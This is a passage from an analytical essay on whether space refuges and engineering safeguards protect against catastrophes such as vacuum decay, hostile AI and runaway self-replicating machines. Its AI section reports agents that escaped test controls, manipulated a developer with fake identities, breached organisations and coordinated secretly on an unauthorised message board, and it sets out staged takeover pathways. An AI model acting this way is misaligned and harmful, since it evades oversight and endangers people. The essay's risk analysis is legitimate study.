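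Results from RHIC later strengthened the case. The particles it produced matched those expected from a source at about 1.6 trillion degrees, while a strangelet would fall apart at tens of billions of degrees. Ellis and colleagues compare making a strangelet at RHIC to producing an ice cube in a furnace. They expected LHC collisions to be at least as hot and to leave fewer of the particles from which a strangelet could form, so the LHC should be even less likely to make one.

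Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, which had commissioned the report. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the safety case for black holes had also changed. In 2003 a CERN group relied on tiny black holes evaporating almost at once, and a later paper argued that some would grow too slowly to matter even if they did not evaporate. A changing argument is a fair reason for outside scrutiny, but the cosmic-ray data are public and anyone can check the calculation.

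### How often could it happen naturally?

Cosmic rays are evidence that colliders are safe only if natural disasters of this kind are rare. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that they are, because of the selection effect mentioned earlier. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that RHIC had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap in its safety report.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the Earth's age to estimate how often such disasters happen. Suppose natural disasters destroy any given region of space at random, once every τ years on average. A region then survives for time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ were one billion years, a region would have only a 5% chance of surviving an extra three billion years, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years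 after the Big Bang, which is fairly late compared with other habitable planets.

They used estimates of when habitable planets formed to conclude with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. The RHIC review had suggested that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, so they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year.

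*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that we can't generally infer the risk to planets from the formation date. Strangelets, for example, can destroy a planet only once it exists, so early and late planets have the same chance of surviving for the few billion years that observers take to evolve. The date does tell us about the risk of vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not it had planets yet. The comment also disputes the figure for colliders.

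Tegmark and Bostrom had separate evidence about strangelets. Mercury, Venus and the other planets have not turned into small dense balls, and astronomers have seen planets of normal size pass in front of other stars. Many stars are also more than ten billion years old. The limit on natural vacuum decay therefore seems reasonable, and the limit on strangelets does not depend on the disputed step. But neither limit covers technology that does something new. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude engineered microbes and nanotechnology, so we can't use their limits to judge the risk from self-copying machines.

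### Why a fast front gives no warning

The warning time before a front arrives is the front's travel time minus the time light takes to cover the same distance. Ord gives the example of a civilisation that expands at half the speed of light. By the time anyone on Earth could see the expansion begin, the front would already have come halfway. It would then appear to approach at the speed of light, because it would cover the remaining half in the time light takes to cross the whole distance.

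A front moving at the speed of light would give no warning. Tegmark and Bostrom note that slower fronts would appear as dark spheres in the sky, but vacuum decay would become visible only as it destroyed the observer.

A settlement nearer the source couldn't send a warning either, since no message travels faster than light. People could stay ahead of such a front only if they had left for some other reason before it started, and they couldn't know that they had to keep going.

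## Would a hostile AI follow people to their refuges?

A superintelligent AI might seek out refuges, whereas vacuum decay would destroy them only because they lay in its path. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise et al., 2023) reports that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised this possibility with Elon Musk in 2012. Musk had explained that he planned to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk hadn't thought of this and was speechless.

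Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, describes the same visit and quotes Hassabis on it. In Isaacson's account, Hassabis told Musk to add AI to the list of disasters that a Mars settlement might protect against. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. Isaacson doesn't mention machines following anyone to Mars.

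Both accounts appeared eleven years after the lunch. The idea may not have been new to Musk. Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* summarises a *Vanity Fair* article by Maureen Dowd, in which Musk wanted a settlement off Earth partly as a "bolt-hole" in case AI turned on humanity. Either he had thought about AI before the lunch, or he still saw Mars as a refuge from it afterwards. In 2023 he told Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing", and that he also needed to work on making AI safe. If Hassabis was right, only the safety work would help against a hostile AI.

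Toby Ord agrees with Hassabis. In *The Precipice*, he calls the risks from unaligned AI and vacuum collapse "almost completely correlated" between planets. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI destroys everyone on Earth and, if it does, a 95% chance that it also destroys a settlement on Mars. The chance of losing both worlds is then 9.5%, so the settlement removes only a twentieth of the risk. If each world instead faced an independent 10% risk, the chance of losing both would be 1%.

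Unlike vacuum decay, a hostile AI would reach Mars only if it had a way to travel and a reason to go, so it is less certain to endanger people on both planets.

### Garrett's case for several planets

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) argues that settling several planets would protect a species from AI. Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, thinks AI is most dangerous while it shares one limited space with the people who built it. If AI destroyed the people on one planet, those on the others might survive and "immediately learn from these failures". People could also use isolated worlds to test advanced AI without risking everyone.

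These two benefits conflict, because people on one world can't immediately share what they learn with the other worlds without a link to them. A test world protects the rest only if people can study the AI there without letting it out.

Garrett mainly wants to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. He proposes AI as a "great filter", an obstacle that stops nearly all civilisations before they spread. On optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, one civilisation able to communicate by radio appears in the galaxy every 100 years on average. If AI destroys each of them within 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time, which would explain why searches have found nothing.

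But this does not account for the AI itself. Garrett writes that a civilisation of machines would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread throughout the galaxy. At his rate, about ten million civilisations would have arisen in the last billion years. If each had only about a one in 14 million chance of leaving behind an AI that spread visibly, there would still be a 50% chance that at least one had done so.

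Garrett answers that the disaster might destroy the AI too, for example if automated weapons started a nuclear war. That would explain the silence, but an AI destroyed with its makers couldn't follow anyone to Mars. His case for settling several planets is therefore strong for AI disasters that end by themselves but much weaker if the AI survives.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) replies to Garrett that some civilisations would get past the danger and combine AI with self-running industry. It would then be hard to explain why they sent out nothing, not even quiet probes or archives. If such probes are too quiet to see, the silent sky is weak evidence about whether AI stays at home.

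A refuge on another planet may also come too late. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries. He also expects AI to be a key tool for building one. If so, AI wouldn't have to follow the settlers, because it would already be running their ships, mines and air supply. Two worlds that relied on the same model could both fail because of the same flaw, even if nothing passed between them.

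### Would a settlement have to let the AI in?

Matthew Rendall questions Ord's claim in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. He accepts that vacuum collapse might reach every world, but argues that an AI that travels as a signal needs a recipient. Most settlements would probably stay in touch with one another, but Rendall doubts that all would. Some groups might leave for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and many of these would cut themselves off on purpose.

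Rendall admits that such isolation would probably have gaps. Some people living under totalitarian governments in the last century managed to hear broadcasts from abroad, and a superintelligence might be very good at getting settlers to listen. But humanity would survive even if only a minority of settlements held out.

How much it helps to have many settlements depends on whether they would fail independently. If ten isolated settlements each had an independent 10% chance of surviving, there would be a 65% chance that at least one survived. But all ten would face the same AI, and a trick that fooled one might fool the rest. If they all survived or failed together, the chance would still be 10%.

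Isolation also depends on the least careful resident. If each person in a settlement of 10,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of opening a forbidden link, the chance that somebody does so within 30 years is 95%.

But listening to a signal is much less dangerous than running a program. An AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A copy would arrive in about 22 hours over a link of 100 megabits per second. A link of one kilobit per second can carry about 20 words of plain text a second, but would take more than 250 years to deliver the model. The settlement would also need a computer powerful enough to run it. People could therefore receive news and warnings from Earth without being able to receive the AI, much as American Samoa heard about influenza by radio.

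A slow link could still carry something harmful. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an alien AI that broadcasts a program to take over the computers of any civilisation that downloads it. It might also send instructions for building a bomb disguised as something else. Either message could be far smaller than the AI, but the instructions would work only if people trusted and followed them.

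Rendall suggests that some settlements might use their own superintelligence to keep hostile signals out. They would then have to solve the same problem that had destroyed the others, and each attempt could produce another hostile AI.

Others might give up modern technology, or lose it in a disaster, and survive for a long time because they had nothing an AI could infect. This could work only on Earth, because people on Mars or anywhere else in the solar system would need machines to breathe.

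### What if it sends machines?

Refusing signals gives no protection against an AI that can build and launch spacecraft. Sending a machine is easier than sending settlers, because a machine needs no air, food or return trip. NASA's New Horizons probe flew past Pluto nine and a half years after it left Earth, so current rockets can reach even the far parts of the solar system.

Such a machine wouldn't have to copy itself. A one-tonne object that hit a settlement at ten kilometres per second would release as much energy as 12 tonnes of TNT, which could break open a pressurised building on the surface. People living deep underground would be safer. Years of flight could also give defenders time to respond, as with attacks between star systems, but only if they were watching. A settlement that had given up its telescopes and rockets to avoid infection would have lost this advantage.

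An AI that wanted as much matter and energy as possible would have a reason to take even a distant moon, whether or not it cared about the few thousand people living there. An AI without that goal might ignore them, as people have mostly left alone the Sentinelese, an isolated tribe in the Andaman Islands.

Naudé gives two reasons why an alien AI might attack humanity, and both could apply to an AI from Earth. The first is this competition for resources. The second is fear, because neither side can be sure of the other's intentions and a weak civilisation might suddenly become much stronger. He illustrates the fear with a simple game in which attacking first is the best choice, because destroying the other side has a positive payoff, being destroyed has a payoff of -1, and leaving each other alone has a payoff of 0.

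That result follows from the game's payoffs, in which an attack has no downside and peace has no benefit. Suppose instead that an attack reduces the AI's payoff by c, and the refuge has a chance p of one day destroying the AI. If the attack is sure to remove that danger and brings no other gain, it is worthwhile only when p is greater than c. For an AI with a planet's resources, c could be tiny, but p might not be negligible, because the people in the refuge could build their own superintelligence. An AI might therefore have the most reason to destroy the settlements that Rendall expects to defend themselves best.

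An AI might also have no wish to expand. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* discusses a 2026 article by Popov, which links human expansion to the pursuit of prestige and argues that a rational AI would stay at home. The paper agrees about human prestige but argues that whether expansion is rational depends on the AI's goal. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or reduce the risk of its own destruction could have good reason to spread. This seems the stronger position, because many goals would justify some expansion, while Popov's conclusion has to hold for every AI. But an AI that wants to spread doesn't necessarily want to hunt people down, so the paper's argument only partly supports Ord's claim.

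### What has AI done so far?

An AI that started on one company's computers would have to get through several stages before it could threaten a distant refuge. Hostile software could skip the last two if the refuge accepted it over a link.

| Stage | What the AI would need | Observed by October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach outside computers | A way past its developer's controls | Yes, during tests |
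| Copy itself | Its own files and computers that can run them | Some of the skills, in controlled tests |
| Keep the copies running | Money, electricity and computing power | Some of the skills, in controlled tests |
| Do without people | Mines, power stations and chip factories that run themselves | No |
| Travel to other worlds | Spacecraft and launchers under its control | No |

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real systems during testing. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described an unusually permissive test in which an Anthropic agent (a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own) created fake identities and then tried to manipulate a real developer into approving malicious code. No known harm resulted.

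Anthropic had disclosed a few days earlier that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Like NotPetya, the package could spread through software that people install, but it was a program and not a copy of the model.

The UK institute has also tested the individual skills an AI would need to copy itself. In controlled settings, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. When the institute published its RepliBench tests in April 2025, it concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. They could do many parts of the task but often failed identity checks and had trouble keeping copies running reliably. That conclusion may already be out of date, given the steep rise since 2023, but copying itself would still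 be harder for an AI on the open internet than in a controlled test, because owners may notice an intruder and shut it out.

Success rates on separate skills also overstate the chance of completing the whole task. If copying took five steps in a row, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be one in 3.2 million. At 60% per step, it would be about 8%. These combined chances are not the institute's estimates, but they show how quickly the risk could grow as the skills improve.

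Even an 8% success rate could be enough for an outbreak if each copy made 13 attempts, because the reproduction number R would then be just above 1. If the first failed attempt led people to shut the copy down, R would stay far below 1. A large model also needs specialised chips, most of which are in data centres where people can cut the power. This gives it far fewer places to go than a worm that runs on ordinary office computers.

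The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was evidence of coordination among AI agents, but it was not a case of runaway copying. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

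The message board matters more than the break-in for the argument about refuges, because the agents were supposed to work separately and found a way to communicate anyway. A settlement that tried to isolate its computers might also overlook a channel. But people on Mars could turn off every receiver that picks up signals from Earth, an advantage the agents' supervisors lacked.

None of these incidents comes close to the last two stages in the table. Today's AI depends on people to make its chips and supply its electricity. If an AI killed everyone on Earth while it still depended on them, perhaps with the engineered virus that Garrett fears, its computers would eventually fail for lack of repairs. A self-sufficient settlement that had kept the virus out and did not rely on the AI could then outlast both the AI and the virus.

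A hostile AI that planned ahead would have reason to wait to attack until its own factories could replace people. By then it might also be able to build spacecraft, and distance would protect a settlement on Mars much less. Such a refuge is therefore most useful against an AI that attacks too early, and only if the settlement can already survive without Earth.

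## Can a self-replicating machine be built so that it cannot run away?

Engineers who want self-copying machines for ordinary work, such as starting an industry on the Moon, have a strong reason to limit how those machines spread, and they have proposed several ways to do it. An AI that wanted its machines to reach every refuge would have no reason to use them.

*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines an autonomous replicator as a device that has both the machinery to build another like itself and the instructions for doing so. A device missing either one can copy itself only with outside help. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of five abilities a machine would need to run away in the wild. It would have to move about, keep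 out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light, store and read a complete blueprint, break down whatever materials it found, and build with the results. Designers can leave some of these abilities out, or include them all and add something that makes the copying stop.

### Factories that do not copy themselves

The molecular factory that Phoenix and Drexler proposed in 2004 leaves out most of the list. Its tools would stay in place and join tiny blocks into larger and larger parts until the product was finished. Jacobstein says that a tool removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

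Production could still grow quickly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a scheme in which tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling their number each time. But the arms need outside sources of ready-made parts, power and control signals, and they stop building when the surfaces are full or the supplies run out.

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that self-replication is a poor test of whether a machine is dangerous. The robotic arms copy themselves but can't run away, while a factory that never copies itself might build a product that copies itself and runs away. Jacobstein likewise thinks the main risk lies in what people choose to make. A safe factory therefore also needs some control over the designs people can give it.

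### Instructions from outside

In a broadcast architecture, a central computer sends building instructions to many simple machines that don't store them, so the machines stop copying themselves when the signal stops. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls this design "inherently safe", especially if the computer is large and under people's direct control. The design also makes the machines smaller and lets their owners switch them to a new product at any time.

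Freitas and Merkle compare the arrangement to a living cell, where up to ten million ribosomes build proteins from messages that the nucleus sends out. It could fail in the way a cell does when a virus inserts its own messages and the ribosomes build proteins for more viruses. Anyone with a transmitter could control machines that followed any correctly formed signal.

Encryption would help, because the machines could ignore instructions from a sender without the right key. But an intruder might take over the real transmitter, as the NotPetya attackers took over the updates of a Ukrainian tax program. Every machine would then receive the same harmful instructions. A machine with enough spare memory might also record its instructions and replay them, in which case switching off the transmitter would no longer stop it.

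Distance makes the method less practical. Machines on Mars could keep copying themselves for up to 22 minutes after a transmitter on Earth shut down. A probe at another star would get its instructions years late. Freitas's design would take 500 years to build a copy, so people would have to keep transmitting for centuries.

### A missing ingredient

A machine can also depend on something that nature doesn't supply, much as people depend on vitamins that their bodies can't make. Freitas and Merkle call this a vitamin architecture. If each machine contains a milligram of an artificial catalyst and its owners have made only one kilogram, there can never be more than a million machines at once, however fast they work and whatever errors get into their programs.

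Some robots are already limited by their need for supplied parts. Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse* describes Amira Abdel-Rahman's robots, which are made of small pieces that join magnetically. Such a robot could copy itself only where someone had left it more pieces. The self-copying DNA robots of 2023 had the same limitation.

The safeguard fails if the machine can use a natural substitute or make the ingredient itself. A machine that can build almost anything is especially likely to be able to make it. The ingredient could also become common if manufacturers started using the same catalyst in other products, and the machine might then find it in any rubbish dump.

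Alex Ellery, whose proposals for finding old probes on the Moon came up earlier, has suggested controlling lunar machines by withholding centrally supplied materials. He accepts that this would not work for interstellar probes, which have to use whatever materials they find.

### Counting generations

A generation counter can stop a machine from copying itself even when it has everything else it needs. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, takes the idea from telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Human telomeres shorten each time a cell divides, and after about 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. Ellery's machine would have a tail of blank memory cells and would physically remove one in each generation. Copying would end when the tail ran out. He prefers a physical tail to a number in software because it is more robust.

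If every machine makes r copies per generation, the number of machines after i generations is

P = (1 + r)^i.

If each machine makes one copy and the limit is 20 generations, P is 2^20, or 1,048,576. If each makes two copies, 13 generations produce 1.6 million machines. Ellery suggests 24 generations of two copies each for exploring the galaxy. He gives the total as 424 billion, but his formula gives 282 billion.

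The parent's tail has to get shorter along with the copy's. When a cell divides, two cells with shorter telomeres replace it, but a machine still exists after it builds a copy. If only the copies had shorter tails, the original machine could go on building for ever, as could all its descendants except those in the twentieth generation. After 100 rounds of copying, there could be 7 × 10^20 machines instead of a million.

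Now suppose the counter works as planned but one copy in a billion loses it. The table shows the risk when each machine makes one copy per generation.

| Limit (generations) | Machines | Chance that at least one loses its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | One in a million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.1% |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 66% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | Practically certain |

As with Wiley's missions, the risk adds up, reaching 65% over 1,000 projects limited to 20 generations each. An escaped machine could have a million descendants after another 20 generations and a trillion after 40. The counter still makes an escape easier to recognise, because any machine that keeps copying after the others have stopped must be faulty.

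For 282 billion probes, the same failure rate would mean about 282 escapes. Keeping the chance of even one escape below 1% would require fewer than one copy in 28 trillion to lose the limit.

Ellery also found a weakness in his design. The tail should be reliable if each machine makes one copy per generation, but to make two, the machine needs an extra counter. If that counter jams, the machine may never stop. He compares this to cancer. Cells in 85% to 90% of human tumours make telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and most other tumours lengthen their telomeres in a different way.

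As a last layer, Ellery proposes a stored computer virus that activates when a machine begins a third copy in the same generation. The virus would attack the neural networks that control the machine. It could set all their connections to zero, but thin metal whiskers sometimes grow on circuits and might reconnect them. Ellery therefore prefers a virus that makes the networks output only their own settings, which would make them useless for building anything. The trigger would need its own way of counting, because it might never detect the third copy if it relied on the jammed counter.

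### Catching a faulty copy

Error detection stops a machine whose instructions have changed. The Foresight guidelines, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. The faulty copy then couldn't build anything, whereas in an ordinary program one wrong digit might disable the counter and leave everything else working.

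A check value has a similar effect. The parent calculates a short number from the whole blueprint, and the copy repeats the calculation before it starts work. If the two numbers differ, the copy shuts down. If the number has 64 binary digits, a random error has about one chance in 18 billion billion of leaving it unchanged.

Error-correcting codes, which Ellery and a colleague proposed in 2019, also repair mistakes. A simple method is to keep three copies of the blueprint and take a majority vote on each digit. If the blueprint has a billion binary digits and copying gets one in a million wrong, a single copy would contain about 1,000 errors. The vote fails only where at least two of the three copies are wrong, which reduces the expected number of errors to 0.003.

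Ellery would store the blueprint in magnetic memory, which resists radiation and which lunar machines could make from local materials. For a program that never changes, he suggests a version in which each digit depends on whether a wire passes through a magnetic ring or around it, so changing the program would mean rewiring the memory. At his figure of 2.5 million digits per cubic metre, though, one copy of a billion-digit blueprint would fill 400 cubic metres.

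All these checks run on hardware that the parent machine built. A faulty checker that always reported a match would accept any blueprint. Error detection also does not limit the number of machines, because a perfect copy of a machine with no counter passes every test.

Kowald thought that small copying faults would eventually bring replicators to a halt. Ellery replies that error correction and precise manufacturing would prevent this decline. That is good for a probe that has to work for many generations, but it could make an escape worse because the escaped machine would also last longer.

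### How much do extra checks add?

Suppose a machine has two counters, either of which can stop it, and each fails in one copy in a billion. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one copy in a billion billion. For a million copies, the second counter reduces the chance of an escape from one in a thousand to about one in a trillion. A third independent counter would divide the risk by another billion.

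The real gain is smaller because faults can build up. A machine that has lost one counter still works and passes the fault on, so its descendants only have to lose the other. Over 20 generations, this raises the chance of an escape about 19-fold, to one in 50 billion. Designers could avoid this by making each counter shut the machine down when the other is missing.

Shared faults do much more harm, as they do among backup sites. If one copy in a trillion suffers damage that disables every counter, the chance of an escape rises to one in a million. One counter combined with an artificial ingredient and an encrypted blueprint would probably be safer than three counters, because damage to the memory can't supply the missing ingredient.

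Cancer gives a rough idea of how well several layers of protection can work. Besides telomeres, human cells have systems that repair DNA and genes that stop or kill a damaged cell. Ellery attributes about 30% of deaths in developed countries to cancer. If a body's cells divide 10^16 times in a lifetime, as Wiley assumed, a fatal runaway occurs only about once in every 3 × 10^16 divisions.

### Escape rates in engineered bacteria

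Engineered bacteria provide the closest experimental evidence. Biologists have given some bacteria safeguards meant to kill them outside the laboratory, and have measured the escape rate, the share of cells that survive anyway. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a rate below one in 100 million. A litre of dense culture can hold about 10^12 cells, so about 10,000 would survive even at that rate.

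An early approach was to remove a bacterium's ability to make a natural nutrient. This often fails because the bacterium can get the nutrient from its surroundings or from other microbes. In 2015, Alexis Rovner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had made three essential proteins in *E. coli* depend on a synthetic amino acid, a protein building block that the bacteria could not find in nature. Without the amino acid, the team found no survivors among about 10^11 cells after a week on solid food or 20 days in liquid.

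This is strong evidence, but finding no survivors among 10^11 cells shows only that the true rate is probably below three in 10^11. An industrial tank of 100,000 litres could hold 10^17 cells. At a rate just under that limit, about three million could escape.

Other teams have tested combined safeguards and long-term stability. Also in 2015, Ryan Gallagher and colleagues combined switches that control essential genes with enzymes that cut up the cell's DNA unless people supply certain chemicals. They reported an escape rate below 1.3 in a trillion. In 2021, Aditya Kunjapur and colleagues reported growing bacteria for 100 days while gradually reducing the supply of a synthetic amino acid. The bacteria adapted to a tenth of the original concentration, but the team saw none that could live without the amino acid.

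Kill switches, which make a cell destroy itself on a signal, are harder to maintain. A cell with a broken switch survives when the others die, and its descendants take over. In 2022, Austin Rottinghaus and colleagues built switches with redundant parts into a probiotic strain of *E. coli* and used them to kill the bacteria inside mice.

Containment matters more when an organism has fewer natural enemies. Akos Nyerges and colleagues announced in 2023 that they had changed the genetic code of *E. coli* so that viruses could not infect it. Because this might help the bacteria compete in the wild, the team also made them depend on a synthetic amino acid.

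Of the safeguards proposed for machines, these experiments most directly support making the machine depend on an artificial ingredient, but the results so far come only from the laboratory. Ellery similarly notes that nobody has shown self-spreading vaccines, which would be carried by viruses with a limited lifetime, to be effective in the wild.

Machines could be more reliable than bacteria because digital checks can catch errors that cells miss. But they would be much harder to test. Biologists can grow 10^11 bacteria in a few days. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one machine in a billion loses its limit, engineers would have to make about three billion copies without a single failure. If the limit were unreliable, the test itself could start the disaster.

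### What the safeguards leave open

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing began drafting guidelines at a workshop in California in February 1999. The June 2000 version says artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Besides broadcast control, artificial "vitamins" and encryption, it recommends expiry dates, records for tracing copies, and control systems that keep separate parts of a machine from working on their own.

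The guidelines are voluntary. Their first corporate supporter was Zyvex, a nanotechnology company where both Freitas and Merkle worked. By 2006, Jacobstein had turned them into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Rating itself could help a careful team find its mistakes, but self-ratings provide little assurance that less careful teams comply.

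None of these safeguards can stop someone from building a machine without them. Jacobstein concedes that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get around most of the controls. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, also accepts that a safe version of a technology doesn't rule out a dangerous one.

Still, some designs would be harder for such a person to misuse. If only a counter limited a replicator, a thief would just have to remove the counter. But someone who stole the factory that Phoenix and Drexler describe would still have to work out how to make it move, survive outdoors and feed on raw materials.

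## What rules, monitoring and backup designs would limit the damage?

Safeguards built into one machine don't stop someone from building another without them. Rules might stop that person before the machine is released. After a release, monitoring and defence have to work quickly. If all of these fail, what survives depends on how the backups were designed.

### Should people give up the technology?

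Bill Joy, a computer engineer who co-founded Sun Microsystems, made the best-known call to limit dangerous technologies in an essay for *Wired* (Joy, 2000). He warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had built nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. He doubted that people could escape by settling other stars, because the danger might follow them. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by restricting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

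Joy's model was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to copy, so a country may be safer if nobody creates them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this decision into an international ban.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle argue that trying to block the research would make the world more dangerous. They expect a ban to fail, and to slow mainly the responsible groups that would otherwise develop defences. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who notes that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later hit London. The missiles came about seventy years after the law, so this is weak evidence. The biological weapons treaty is a better example of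 a ban failing. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) notes that the Soviet Union and several other countries secretly expanded their weapons programmes after signing it.

A ban could reduce the risk even if some groups ignored it. Suppose each group able to build a dangerous replicator has a 0.1% chance per year of releasing one, and a working defence is ten years away. With 100 such groups, the chance of a release before the defence is ready is 63%. If a ban cut the number of groups to five but delayed the defence until year 40, the chance would fall to 18%. If 50 groups remained, with the same delay, it would rise to 86%. A ban that makes the wait four times as long therefore has to remove more than three quarters of the groups to reduce the risk. This assumes that a defence is possible, which Joy doubted.

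The two sides were closer than they sounded. In 2000, Freitas recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that find their own materials. Phoenix and Drexler wrote in 2004 that building anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine "can and should be prohibited". Joy said in late 2003 that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start". They still disagreed about how much to ban. Joy wanted to restrict knowledge, whereas Freitas and Merkle wanted to ban the most dangerous machines and regulate the rest according to risk, as governments do with explosives, which range from highway flares that anyone can buy to nuclear weapons that only a few states may possess.

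A narrow ban allows useful work to continue, but only helps if its drafters correctly predict which technologies will be dangerous. Freitas exempted living organisms because guidelines on genetic engineering already covered them, so his moratorium would not have covered mirror bacteria, which now seem closer to being built than any foraging machine. Mirror bacteria are also an unusually good candidate for relinquishment, since few scientists want to make them and most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

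### Who would enforce the rules?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was among those who rejected relinquishment. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Hughes thinks guidelines can buy time but that voluntary rules are not enough. He wants international agencies with the right to inspect laboratories, backed by economic sanctions and, as a last resort, military force.

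Countries have resisted much weaker arrangements. The United States and Russia never agreed to anytime, anywhere inspections of each other's nuclear sites. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001, when the Bush administration objected that inspections could expose company secrets and American biodefence research. Replicators would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because a small laboratory might be able to make them. Joy admitted that checking compliance would reduce privacy and commercial secrecy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they would suffer greatly for it.

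Rules are easier to enforce where everyone depends on the same equipment. Hughes describes a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church for machines that write DNA. Manufacturers would fit them with electronic locators, program them to refuse the sequences of dangerous pathogens, sell them only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. The largest artificial intelligence models now seem open to similar inspection because they need data centres full of specialised chips, although Hughes thought there was no comparable place to inspect for artificial intelligence. There is still no such place for an ordinary computer worm.

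Restricting publication is another way to limit who can build something dangerous. In 2005, Joy and Kurzweil, despite their disagreement, jointly condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Nobody can withdraw such information once it is public, but it can also help vaccine developers.

Somebody also has to pay for defences that may never be used, and Hughes doubts that private companies will, because protection against a hypothetical apocalypse is not an attractive market. A US programme started in 2004 offered drug companies billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments against biological weapons, and still had trouble attracting them. Hughes proposes public funding, partly from a tax on the companies that profit from the risky technologies.

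Hughes concedes that powerful world agencies may sound as unrealistic as giving up the technologies altogether. He answers in part that open societies make monitoring easier, because unions, journalists and citizens' groups can raise the alarm. This would help with accidents and careless companies, but much less with a secret military programme, which he considers one of the main threats.

### How much does a late discovery cost?

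Suppose an outbreak weighs one kilogram when it first becomes detectable and doubles every day. After ten days it weighs 2^10, or 1,024, kilograms, so every ten days of delay leaves about a thousand times as much to clean up.

| Delay in finding it | Weight of the outbreak |
|---|---|
| None | 1 kilogram |
| 10 days | 1 tonne |
| 20 days | 1,050 tonnes |
| 30 days | 1.07 million tonnes |

Suppose a clean-up force can destroy 100 tonnes at the end of each day. If there are M tonnes one morning, there are 2M − 100 the next. The force can eliminate an outbreak of 99 tonnes within seven days, but an outbreak of 101 tonnes grows to 228 in a week and keeps growing. The outbreak passes the critical 100 tonnes during the seventeenth day. A force a thousand times as large would extend this deadline by only ten days. Sensors that could detect a gram instead of a kilogram would also gain ten days, probably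 for far less money.

For faster replicators, even excellent sensors add little warning time. Instruments that detect a 1% dimming of sunlight would give only three and a half hours' warning of the airborne replicators described earlier. Freitas suggested that better versions of the dust monitors used in computer chip factories might detect them at a hundred-millionth of full coverage. This millionfold gain in sensitivity would add only ten and a half hours, for a total of about 14 hours' warning.

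Freitas recommended that satellites continuously monitor the whole planet in infrared, at first by extending the work of existing climate satellites. They would track the amount of living matter and look for unexplained hot spots. Because slow or dormant machines give off little heat, he also proposed sampling land, sea and air directly. Mirror bacteria would need separate tests.

Monitoring also has to cover the right places. Freitas thinks the highest near-term risk might come from a simple replicator that eats a single common material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Vehicles would carry it along the roads. Regular inspection and decontamination might stop it, but false alarms would take up much of the inspectors' time. A million sensors that each gave one false alarm every three years would produce about 900 a day, and a real outbreak would double with each day spent checking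 them.

### Could prepared defenders catch up?

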